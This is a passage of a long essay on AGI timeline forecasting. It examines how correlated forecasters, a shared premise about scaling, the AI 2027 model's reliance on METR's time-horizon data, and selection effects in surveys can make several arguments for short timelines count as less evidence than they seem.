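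Six forecasters count as six independent ones if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. At r = 0.6 they count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6), or 1.5. A seventh would raise the total to 1.52, and no number of further forecasters could raise it above 1.67. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) describe what another correlated expert adds as "usually very little".

A correlation of 0.6 is at the low end of what researchers have found in other fields. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make the thirteen equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling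 and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. Clemen and Winkler's formula depends on the correlation between forecasters' errors, but the *Time* figure is a correlation between their forecasts. Some of that agreement could come from skill, since people who predict sales well tend to make similar predictions.

Broomell and Budescu also modeled why experts agree. Their model includes how many pieces of information experts have, how they weigh them, how reliably they use them, and how closely the pieces are correlated with each other. This correlation turned out to be central. In the simplest case, each forecaster relies on a single indicator that nobody else uses and reads it without error, so the correlation between any two forecasts equals the correlation between their indicators.

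For example, one person might expect AGI soon because of METR's time horizons, and another because of AI companies' revenue. But if time horizons and revenue are both growing mainly because companies are buying more chips, both forecasts depend on the same trend. Two people's forecasts may therefore not be independent, even if they give different reasons.

Averaging forecasts works better when the forecasters make different mistakes. Broomell and Budescu cite a 1978 result by Hogarth, who showed that adding forecasters whose judgments are less correlated with the rest of the group's can improve the average more than adding the most accurate ones.

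### Does it help if the methods differ?

Forecasters who use the same method often make the same mistakes, so agreement between different methods seems more convincing. Philosophers of science have argued about this for decades.

The population biologist Richard Levins defended the idea in 1966. Every mathematical model of a population contains false simplifications, so he recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Wimsatt extended this from models to instruments and the senses. We trust that a table is real partly because we see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way.

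Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized Levins's method in 1993. According to *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010), they thought the idea of robustness lacked a proper definition. They also objected that it is a way of confirming a result without new observations, and thought it worked only in unusual circumstances. If one of several models is certainly true, whatever they all imply must be true, but if all the models are false, they could all be wrong in the same way.

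Levins wanted his models to share a biological assumption. Agreement between them can't test that assumption, because they all make it. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova later argued that models are rarely independent in the way the method requires. *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) tries to answer that objection.

Suppose three people fit different curves to METR's data and all get AGI dates near 2030. They have learned that the date doesn't depend much on the choice of curve, which is useful, but nothing new about AI. They all assume the trend will continue, so if it is about to break, all three are wrong.

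Orzack and Sober's complaint about the lack of new observations doesn't apply to someone who gathers new evidence from different sources. But even then, Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that varied evidence can be weaker than uniform evidence. In their model, a source is either reliable and always gives the right answer, or unreliable and answers at random.

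Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, and a 20% chance that any given forecasting group is reliable. Each analysis from an unreliable group concludes at random, 20% of the time, that AGI is coming. If two groups each publish one analysis and both conclude that AGI is coming, her probability of AGI should rise to 56%. If one group publishes two analyses that both reach that conclusion, it should rise to 64%. An unreliable group would reach the conclusion twice only 4% of the time, so the repetition is good evidence that the group is reliable.

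In general, two groups are better than one if (1 − t)(1 − a) is less than one half, where t is the chance that a group is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable group gives a positive answer. In the example, the product is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so one group is better. If the outsider thought each group had a 60% chance of being reliable, and unreliable groups gave positive answers half the time, the product would be 0.2. Two groups would then take her from 20% to 80%, while one group would take her only to 64%.

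Bovens and Hartmann also found that more supporting reports can lower confidence. Suppose the outsider distrusts a company head, who would in fact announce almost any sign of AGI, whether or not it had appeared. He announces one weak sign, and she becomes slightly more confident that AGI is near. When he announces a different weak sign a month later, she mostly learns that he announces everything, and she becomes less confident than she was after the first announcement.

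But unreliable AGI forecasters probably don't answer at random, since a group with a bad theory will probably still have it next year. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) changes the model so that unreliable sources are biased in a consistent direction. Fully independent sources then provide stronger evidence than fully dependent ones. In the first example, suppose an unreliable group has a 20% chance of always predicting AGI soon. The group's first positive analysis raises the outsider's probability to 36%, and a second from the same group adds nothing. Positive analyses from two independent groups still raise it to 56%.

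Even in Claveau's model, more independence doesn't always help when sources are partly dependent. Claveau and Grenier found further exceptions in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, including some in which the sources are probably reliable. Their formulas allow cases like this one. Suppose an AI would never achieve a certain feat unless AGI was near, and would achieve it half the time if it was. Two independent laboratories look for such feats. Each has a 60% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable laboratory reports success half the time. If both report the same feat, the outsider's probability that AGI is near rises from 20% to 68%. If they report two different feats of this kind, it rises only to 61%. The second report of the same feat helps more because one real feat would be enough to show that AGI is near, and her main doubt is whether it happened.

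Claveau and Grenier conclude that the preference for varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, made the sources more realistic by letting reliable ones make random errors and biased ones depart from their bias. The rule still failed, but in considerably fewer cases. The most likely fault in AGI forecasts is a persistent bias, so different sources are usually worth more than repeated reports from one source, provided the different sources don't share the bias.

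### Are the forecasting methods independent?

Sarma and colleagues rely on this kind of agreement when they argue that the evidence is stronger because forecasts from independent methods have shifted to earlier dates. The shifts they describe are large. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour fell by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five.

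These methods seem far from independent. The two survey dates came from the same survey, so their moving together is weak confirmation. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and people who made forecasts by other methods saw it too. If ChatGPT was good evidence that AGI was closer than people had thought, everyone who moved their forecast earlier was right to do so, but they were all reacting to the same evidence.

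The methods also influence each other. Sarma and colleagues write that projections based on computing power, such as Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, are shaping expectations across research, industry and government, so some people who answer surveys or bet on AGI dates will have read those projections. The RAND review's own analysis largely assumes that investment and progress will continue on roughly their current course. If they don't, forecasts from every method that relies on the same assumption could be too early.

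There is some evidence on the other side. The review notes that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. This suggests that shared information doesn't make forecasts identical. If their errors aren't perfectly correlated, a second method adds some information.

By Clemen and Winkler's formula, the three methods are worth roughly 1.9 independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and about 1.2 if the correlation is 0.8. Nobody yet knows which is closer, because measuring the errors requires forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks them. They are probably right that agreement between the methods strengthens the signal, but it may strengthen it only a little.

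### What overdetermination predicts about a believer

If several independent arguments are each enough to show that AGI is coming soon, well-informed people who expect it should accept several of them, including ones they don't usually mention. Herd, for example, should find Lifland's argument from benchmarks and gaps sound and sufficient on its own, even though he would not have thought of using it himself. These people should also change their forecasts only slightly if they give up any one argument.

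The first prediction has some support, since most people who expect AGI soon hold more than one reason for it. But only two of the ten replies to Sotala combined many considerations. That isn't strong evidence against overdetermination, because people answering a forum question may well give only their favourite argument. Even when someone holds several reasons, their belief isn't overdetermined if each reason is too weak to support a short timeline without the others.

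A community can also have several sufficient arguments for a conclusion even if no member has more than one. Suppose five researchers each know a different argument for AGI by 2036, and each argument would be sufficient. If one argument fails, the researcher who relied on it should change her forecast a great deal, but the other four won't need to change theirs. The prediction that forecasts will change little when one argument fails therefore applies only to people who know and accept several of the arguments.

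A small change in a forecast can have other causes too. Ruth's forecast fell only from 60% to 57% when she lost her chart. The same would happen if she had several other arguments that were each sufficient, but her forecast depended on her unspoken claim about present methods.

A more informative test is to see how a person's forecast changes as they lose one argument after another. With four independent routes, the forecast starts at 76% and falls to 66%, 51%, 30% and finally zero, so each loss lowers it by more than the last. If a person's forecast depends on several arguments, it should fall in a similar way, though other sources of uncertainty may keep it above zero. If Ruth still put the chance of AGI at 57% after losing every argument she could name, none of those arguments had been supporting her forecast.

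## Do the different arguments rest on one shared premise?

If Ruth still gave AGI a 57% chance after losing every argument she could name, her forecast would have to rest on an unstated premise. Hers is that present methods can reach AGI without any fundamentally new idea. Someone else may cite company revenue or quote an insider and rely on the same premise without mentioning it. If most people who expect AGI soon rely on this premise, their arguments differ much less than they seem to, and one discovery against it could undermine nearly all of them.

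One way to look for a shared premise is to suppose that a claim is false and see which arguments still hold. The most common claims are that scaling today's methods with small improvements will be enough to reach AGI, that progress on familiar tasks will carry over to unfamiliar ones, and that automated AI research will remove the remaining obstacles.

### Claims that could be the shared crux

Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether scaling can produce AGI the "capability crux" and describe it as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Some researchers expect today's designs to reach AGI with more computing power, more data and incremental improvements. They point to scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink in a regular way as developers train it with more computing power and data. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude. Other researchers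 think today's systems lack something that more computing power won't supply, such as a model of how the world works or a grasp of cause and effect.

According to Sarma and colleagues, people who think scaling is enough tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think AGI will also require some targeted innovations expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Those who think deep learning (the training of large neural networks) will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later.

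If scaling isn't enough, the argument from computing power fails. Time horizons and revenue become weaker evidence that AGI is near, because both trends could level off before AGI. Herd's argument partly holds, because he expected developers to add memory and self-directed learning, though he thought they could do this without a breakthrough. Porby's argument holds up better, because porby thought other network designs could take over. The argument from ignorance also holds, since nobody knows how long the missing ideas would take to find.

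The claim about unfamiliar tasks matters whenever someone goes from a measured trend to AGI. Benchmarks consist of problems that somebody has already set and knows how to score, whereas an AGI would have to cope with problems nobody has set. Sarma and colleagues report that models do competent work in coding, mathematics and medicine, a much wider range than the AI systems of the previous decade could manage, but have also failed on problems unlike their training data. Because people on both sides of the question expect benchmark scores to keep rising, the review recommends checking whether models from training runs of $10 billion or more also do well on tasks that are really new.

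The claim about automated research assumes less, because today's methods needn't reach AGI themselves if they can produce an AI researcher good enough to find the methods that will. Someone who accepts this claim can therefore agree with much of what critics say about language models and still expect AGI soon. But some critics argue that present systems can't find those methods, because doing so would take the kind of conceptual leap these systems can't reliably make. If they are right, automated research still requires AI that can handle unfamiliar tasks, since finding a new kind of AI is an unfamiliar task.

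### The premise TsviBT was looking for

TsviBT, who writes about AI risk and thinks people working on it focus too much on AGI within ten years, had tried for some time to get people who expect AGI soon to explain their reasoning. The 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is between TsviBT and Demski, who had put the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at about 50%. TsviBT's estimate for 2030 was 1% or less.

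TsviBT reconstructed the usual argument in three steps. AI systems now do many tasks they couldn't do before. They may still do much worse at truly new or creative tasks. But current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too, because the range of tasks AI can do keeps growing.

The last step needs another premise, and TsviBT suggested several. One is that the tasks AI masters are becoming more creative and will continue to. Another is that AI doesn't need to be creative, because an uncreative AI can help human researchers build a creative one within a few years. A third is that AI systems are already creative, which would make the second step false. TsviBT suspected that the missing premise varies from person to person.

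TsviBT argued that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms, which a computer doesn't contain by default. Since nobody has strong evidence that researchers have found most of these ideas, forecasters should spread their probability for AGI's arrival over a long period.

Porby argues that what language models can already do is itself strong evidence that AGI is coming soon. TsviBT thinks people who say this draw only one of the two conclusions they should when a model does something impressive. They conclude that the model is more intelligent than they expected, but not that the task required less intelligence than they thought.

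### How Demski replied

Demski first pointed to a trend in which GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. TsviBT answered that this would not be a coincidence, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

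Demski then argued that developers change their methods when the old ones stop producing improvements. A model trained only to imitate text is limited by what people can write. Around the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI began to train its chat models on human ratings of their answers as well, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. Models trained on problems whose answers a computer can check appeared in 2024. They are limited by what developers can test, which may be far above human level. Demski expected more changes of this size, coming faster as AI became more useful for research.

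TsviBT accepted that the companies would discover more of what they need, but didn't think this was much evidence about timing. A bridge is far more likely to be built where engineers are working on one, but nobody can predict that they will finish within a few years without knowing how much of the problem is left.

TsviBT and Demski also disagreed about data. Language models need far more text than people do to learn the same thing, and TsviBT took this as a sign that the models lack something important. Demski thought so too until he read about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. The researchers matched GPT-2, a model from 2019, by adjusting the design and going over the data more times.

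TsviBT replied that the result just showed how much worse models do with as little data as a human gets. Demski answered that his old view implied even GPT-2's level was impossible, and that nobody should have expected more from such small budgets. The result is evidence against a strict limit on what these models can learn from little data. It is weaker evidence that they could match today's best models that way, which is what Demski needs to show.

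Someone who attended a live debate between the two compared Demski's approach to a game of whack-a-mole. Whenever TsviBT named a weakness of language models, Demski suggested a fix, but there would always be weaknesses nobody had named yet. The attendee thought that to expect superintelligence soon, Demski needed a systematic understanding of intelligence that dealt with all of them in advance. Demski disagreed, because developers who miss a mole can try again. (He thinks making superintelligence safe is harder, because the first miss could be fatal.)

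Unlimited retries are a good reason to think developers will succeed eventually, but they don't determine how long that will take. If ten problems remain and each takes two years to solve, Demski is right about the method, but AGI will arrive later than Demski expects.

Demski's other answer was that AI needn't be very creative to speed up research. He imagined that in two years AI could search all the published ideas about AI, combine them and write working code for the result. With such tools, a professor's vision that would take generations of graduate students thirty years to carry out might take a few weeks. TsviBT thought the important ideas were the kind most researchers never have and a lucky one has once, so more free time and faster coding would probably speed up the search for them by a factor of two or so at most.

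Demski identified a likely "double crux", a claim that could settle their disagreement. The claim is that the designs and training data developers could plausibly use soon are enough to produce the essential ingredients of intelligence. TsviBT doubted this, partly because people rarely write down how they think. A mathematician publishes a proof and leaves out the false starts, so a model's training data includes the proof but not how anyone found it. Demski called this a good point but still expected more of the same kind of progress to be enough.

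By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate from about 50% to about 30%. He had worked out that an intelligence explosion would happen before 2030 only if scaling alone produced it before the money ran out around 2028, or if one or two more changes in training method were enough. Once he had stated it this way, he wasn't sure it was plausible. TsviBT still hadn't heard a good case that models were already slightly creative, or that they would therefore become more so within a couple of years.

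### Which claim was Demski's crux?

Demski gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by July 2030, and most of that estimate apparently depends on new training methods and on AI's help with research. He said that if only the size of training runs changed by then, growing 568-fold as he expected, he would put the chance at no more than 10%.

For a 2025 panel report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed people in the field. About three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were not necessarily rejecting the premise behind short timelines, since Demski could have given the same answer and still have put a 30% chance on superintelligence by 2030.

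Believers could widen the premise to cover any future improvement to today's methods, but then it is hard to imagine what would prove it false. TsviBT similarly complains that calling deep learning the right paradigm for AGI is like saying AGI will be a computer program, which is true but doesn't bring anyone much closer to writing it.

The claim about unfamiliar tasks fits Demski better. In his closing remarks he conceded that the wave of AI-assisted innovation he expects may not come if today's models have no creativity at all, though this depends on what "creative" means. His argument from automated research therefore depends on models being able to go beyond what they have learned, so it doesn't separately support his forecast.

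### Two methods, one curve

Shared premises can be harder to see in a quantitative model. The group behind *AI 2027* published one in April 2025 to forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The model used two methods, and Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each supplied estimates. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the computational physicist titotal, examines both methods.

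One method extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80% success. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and grows until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic thought 1.5 months was enough. The method then adds a few months for the system to become cheap, and shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

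Both forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to steady doubling and 40% to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times on the faster curve add up to a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

In the model, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. titotal reports that a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

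The choice of curve also matters more than the forecasters' disagreement about what a superhuman coder requires. The table uses their starting values and a working year of 2,000 hours, and leaves out the adjustments for cost and faster research.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time with steady doubling | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | About 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
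| 10 years (Lifland) | About 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No finite number | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This delays his date by more than two years with steady doubling, but by only eight months on the faster curve.

The other method is the full version of the "benchmarks plus gaps" argument that Lifland gave Sotala. It first estimates when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. As titotal points out, it then runs the same time-horizon calculation as the first method, but starts later and stops earlier. Finally, it adds time for the gaps. It also makes the same kind of allowance for AI speeding up research. If METR's trend is about to slow down, both methods will therefore give dates that are too early.

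The benchmark influences the forecast less than the method's name implies. The group fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed those choices.

titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data. Both fitted it closely, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, the past trend can't show which is right.

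Lifland and colleagues agreed with this last point in their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), and said the passage could have appeared on their own blog. They paid titotal and another critic $500 each for finding mistakes. After they made the corrections and a few improvements of their own, Lifland's median under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

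But they defended the faster curve and thought they should have given it more weight. Their main reason was that an AI much more capable than people would beat them at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as making plans and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can handle a 1,000-year task needs to learn relatively little to handle a 2,000-year one.

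The group's original write-up acknowledged a weakness in the argument from infinite horizons. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats people. An AI could be better than people at tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon, because it fails more often as tasks get longer.

The group's December 2025 model was heavily restructured but still relied on METR's time horizons. That is reasonable if the trend is a good guide, but agreement between the two models' forecasts, or between the first model's two methods, adds little to the evidence from METR's chart.

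### Counting the same evidence four times

Arguments can copy one another just as the outsider's five believers could, and missing the overlap can be costly. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears four arguments that each favour it 3 to 1. If the four are independent, her odds triple four times:

1 × 3⁴ to 9 = 81 to 9 = 90%

If all four restate one piece of evidence, her odds triple only once:

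1 × 3 to 9 = 3 to 9 = 25%

Two separate pieces of evidence would take her to 50% and three to 75%.

Real arguments usually overlap only in part, so she should ask how much each new argument would move someone who had already accepted the others. Suppose the first argument triples her odds and each of the next three, given those before it, multiplies them by only 1.2. Her odds then rise from 1:9 to about 5.2:9 (3 × 1.2³ ≈ 5.2), which is a probability of about 37%.

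For example, she might start with METR's chart and count it in full. A benchmarks-and-gaps forecast that relies on the same chart then adds only information about the gaps. The opinion of an AI company employee who has read both adds whatever he has learned from unpublished work. If she has been treating the three as independent, she should lower her estimate, but not below 10%, because the overlap isn't evidence against AGI.

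### Searching for cruxes between camps

Few researchers have tried to measure cruxes directly. The most careful attempt was a study of AI risk that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together. The 22 participants included a concerned group of AI experts, who put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%.

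The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates as much as possible. Neither group's estimates moved far towards the other's. The researchers expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

The same design would work well for studying AGI timelines, but the result only partly applies to them. Both groups thought very powerful AI was likely by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen after it arrived. Events by 2030 should also be better evidence about whether AGI arrives by 2036 than about whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. A similar study of timelines might therefore find stronger cruxes. Still, it is discouraging that people who worked together to find their cruxes could explain so little of their disagreement.

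The best evidence about timelines themselves comes from conversations. In November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed when AI would be able to do nearly all jobs that people can do remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was about 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. One possible source of disagreement they discussed was how well AI can transfer what it learns to very different tasks, which is close to the question that divided TsviBT and Demski.

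In a 2025 podcast, Erdil debated his Epoch AI colleague Matthew Barnett about when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Barnett expected this in about 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 or more. Barnett pointed out that AI had advanced quickly in games, language and mathematics once developers found the right approach to each, and thought only one or two major areas might be left. Erdil replied that these advances had happened while computing power grew about a billionfold. He said a further thousandfold increase might be enough for only one more area, and he suspected that more than two or three remained.

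They disagreed mainly about agency, the ability to make sensible plans and carry them out. Erdil described a puzzle in which an AI has to find a password hidden in one of 16 numbered files. If a file is empty, all the files with lower numbers are empty too. The password must be in file 16, because if that file were empty, they all would be. Models of the time searched the files at random, even though some could solve very hard mathematics problems. Erdil saw failures like this as signs of a deep gap, while Barnett thought developers could probably fix them within a few years.

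A commenter on *Do confident short timelines make sense?* had a similar crux. They generally found Demski more persuasive than TsviBT, but doubted short timelines because models were so bad at running a vending machine business or playing Pokémon. The commenter said they would accept short timelines with at least 75% confidence if models started to do such tasks competently.

These exchanges all come back to whether AI can do well outside the tasks it has practised. That question is the best candidate for a crux between the camps, but the evidence is limited because Erdil took part in two of the conversations, and nearly everyone involved belongs to the same small community and reads the same arguments.

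### People who accept the premise and still disagree

Ruth's 60% came from being 80% sure of her premise, with conditional forecasts of 70% if it is true and 20% if it is false. Suppose her friend Omar agrees with both conditional forecasts but is only 20% sure of the premise. His overall estimate is 30%. They disagree only about the premise, so if they settled it, their estimates would match.

Her colleague Lena is as sure of the premise as Ruth is, but thinks everything will take longer. Lena gives AGI by 2036 a 30% chance if present methods are enough and 10% if they aren't, which makes her overall estimate 26%. None of the 34-point gap between her and Ruth comes from disagreement about the premise. If they learned it was false, the gap would shrink, with Ruth at 20% and Lena at 10%, but if they learned it was true, it would grow, with Ruth at 70% and Lena at 30%.

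Many real disagreements look partly like this one. Barnett and Erdil both think computing power is critical, and that the training models receive after learning to imitate text will matter more and more. They don't fully agree on the premise, because Erdil expects to need a new approach, but they also disagree about how many obstacles remain and how long each will take to overcome. Some of the gap may come from their choice of economic growth as the measure, since businesses could be slow to use AI that already exists.

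Forecasters who share a model can still differ widely. Lifland and Jurkovic set different requirements for a superhuman coder, and they also disagreed about when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench. According to titotal, Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

People who share the premise can still disagree widely, partly because it includes no date. Demski counts a paradigm as right for superintelligence if it can get there given reasonable time, talent and other resources. Two people can agree that deep learning passes this test while one expects superintelligence in three years and the other in thirty. Sarma and colleagues identify two further cruxes: how quickly AI will improve once it reaches human level at key tasks, and how quickly the economy will put it to use.

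Someone can also reject the premise and still expect AGI fairly soon. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world and can't plan. Yet Sarma and colleagues note that in 2024 he said reaching it would take "several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer. He thinks a different design will succeed, and he has proposed one.

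## Does the variety come from who is asked and how?

Nearly all the reasons described so far come from people who chose to give them. They answered Sotala on a forum, took part in a debate or wrote an essay, and most of them cared enough about AGI to have a timeline already. The reasons might have been different if other people had been asked, or if the same people had been asked a different question.

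Who gets asked can distort both the forecasts and the reasons. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI and to be asked about it, which makes short timelines look more common than they are. If an interviewer questions only people with short timelines, their reasons will look more varied and less connected to each other than the same reasons do in the whole population.

### How believers end up in the sample

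In late 2018, *Thoughts on short timelines* argued that AGI had at most a 1 or 2% chance of arriving within ten years. Smart people in the effective altruism community tended to put the chance higher, but the essay gave their opinion little weight because it saw these "experts" as largely self-selected, since people who think AGI is close are much more likely to spend years thinking and talking about it.

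This effect can be large even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 computer scientists expect AGI within ten years. If one in five of those 1,000 goes to work on AI safety, and only one in fifty of the other 9,000 does, the field will have 200 believers and 180 others. Then 53% of the field expects AGI within ten years, compared with 10% of all the computer scientists. If a conference invites half of the field's believers and a quarter of the others in the field, believers will make up 69% of the guests.

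The reasons people collect also depend on how interviewers find their subjects. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, the interviewers admit that their sample isn't representative. They approached people through their own contacts, mostly people with something to say agreed, and safety teams are overrepresented. The series is about the dangers of superintelligence, but anyone who collected reasons for short timelines this way would have the same problem.

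An older example is a survey that Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran of its own staff in April 2023. Eighteen people gave a date for AGI, mostly 2030 or 2035. One reader objected that Conjecture's founder had set it up to do safety research for a world where AGI arrives soon. Organisations tend to attract people who agree with their leaders, so the results would probably look much the same whether AGI was near or not. The reader would have taken similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff much more seriously.

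For example, an outsider who gives AGI within ten years a 20% chance might think Conjecture's survey had a 95% chance of producing its result if AGI is near and a 90% chance if it isn't. The survey should then raise her estimate only to 21%. But she might think Facebook's staff had a 30% chance of giving such early dates if AGI is near and a 5% chance if it isn't. If they gave the same answers, her estimate should rise to 60%.

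Conjecture's staff also entered their answers on a form based on a question from Metaculus, whose users were predicting 2031 at the time. The company thought this had probably influenced the answers.

### Why believers' reasons look unrelated

Selection affects reasons through Berkson's paradox. If any one of several traits can get a person into a sample, those traits will tend to look like alternatives in that sample, even if they are unrelated in the population.

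Imagine that there are only four reasons to expect AGI soon: METR's chart, the growth of computing power, a theory of what today's models lack, and trust in insiders. Each convinces 10% of people, and being convinced by one tells you nothing about whether the others convince the same person. Any one of them is enough for a short timeline. The share of people with short timelines is then:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

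The share who accept exactly one reason is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29%. That is 85% of everyone with a short timeline. In a population of 10,000, the numbers are:

| Reasons accepted | People | Share of those with short timelines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,561 | |
| One | 2,916 | 85% |
| Two | 486 | 14% |
| Three | 36 | 1% |
| Four | 1 | Less than 0.1% |

If an interviewer picks two of the 3,439 believers at random, there is about a two-in-three chance that they have no reason in common. Everyone in this example reasons honestly from something that convinced them, but the interviewer might conclude that believers settle on the forecast first and then each find a different excuse.

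The reasons will also seem to exclude one another. In the whole population, 10% of people trust insiders, whether or not they accept METR's chart. Among believers, the share is 10% for those who accept the chart and 37% for those who don't, because believers who reject the chart must have got their short timeline from something else.

The example is too simple because most people who expect AGI soon hold more than one reason. If a short timeline required at least two reasons, only 5% of the example's population would expect AGI soon, and 93% of those people would accept exactly two reasons. Their answers would still differ because there are six possible pairs.

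The effect depends on the reasons being fairly uncommon and unrelated. If each of the four reasons independently convinced half the population, 94% of people would have short timelines, and only 27% of them would rely on a single reason. If the same 10% of people accepted all four reasons, every believer could give the same list. Interviews with believers alone can't show which case is closer to the truth. Researchers would also have to ask people with long timelines which reasons they accept.

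The same arithmetic applies to doubters. If any one of several unrelated objections is enough to make someone expect AGI late, most doubters in a group will hold only one, and the group's objections will seem unrelated too.

### How much the groups differ

Forecasts vary widely between groups. The 2026 Summit on Existential Security was a small event for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly.

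AI Impacts, which runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers, published its latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

The table sets these two surveys beside the spring 2026 forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

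| Group | When they answered | What has to happen | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees (59 public responses) | February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that an affordable AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
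| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, asked about tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, asked about occupations | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

The summit's median is 17 years earlier than the institute's experts' median, although the two groups answered within about three months of each other. Their definitions don't obviously explain the gap. The institute's definition is stricter because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, but the summit's includes physical jobs. One attendee said their own dates would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer work.

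Who is asked probably matters more than how. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career preparing for it, so few such people become leaders in AI safety. The latest median date for AGI that any surveyed attendee gave was 2045. One critic of the survey added that the organisers had partly chosen guests who already shared a set of ideas. An organiser replied that this was fair to say of an event about existential risk.

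Selection seems to have narrowed the range of dates. Half of the median dates given at the summit fell between 2031 and 2036. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, by one critic's reading of its graph, the middle half of the answers about full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120. A group of believers can therefore agree closely about when AGI will arrive, even though their reasons seem to have little in common because of Berkson's paradox.

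The institute's medians look earlier than they should because they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. For someone with exactly the median answers, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% around 2057.

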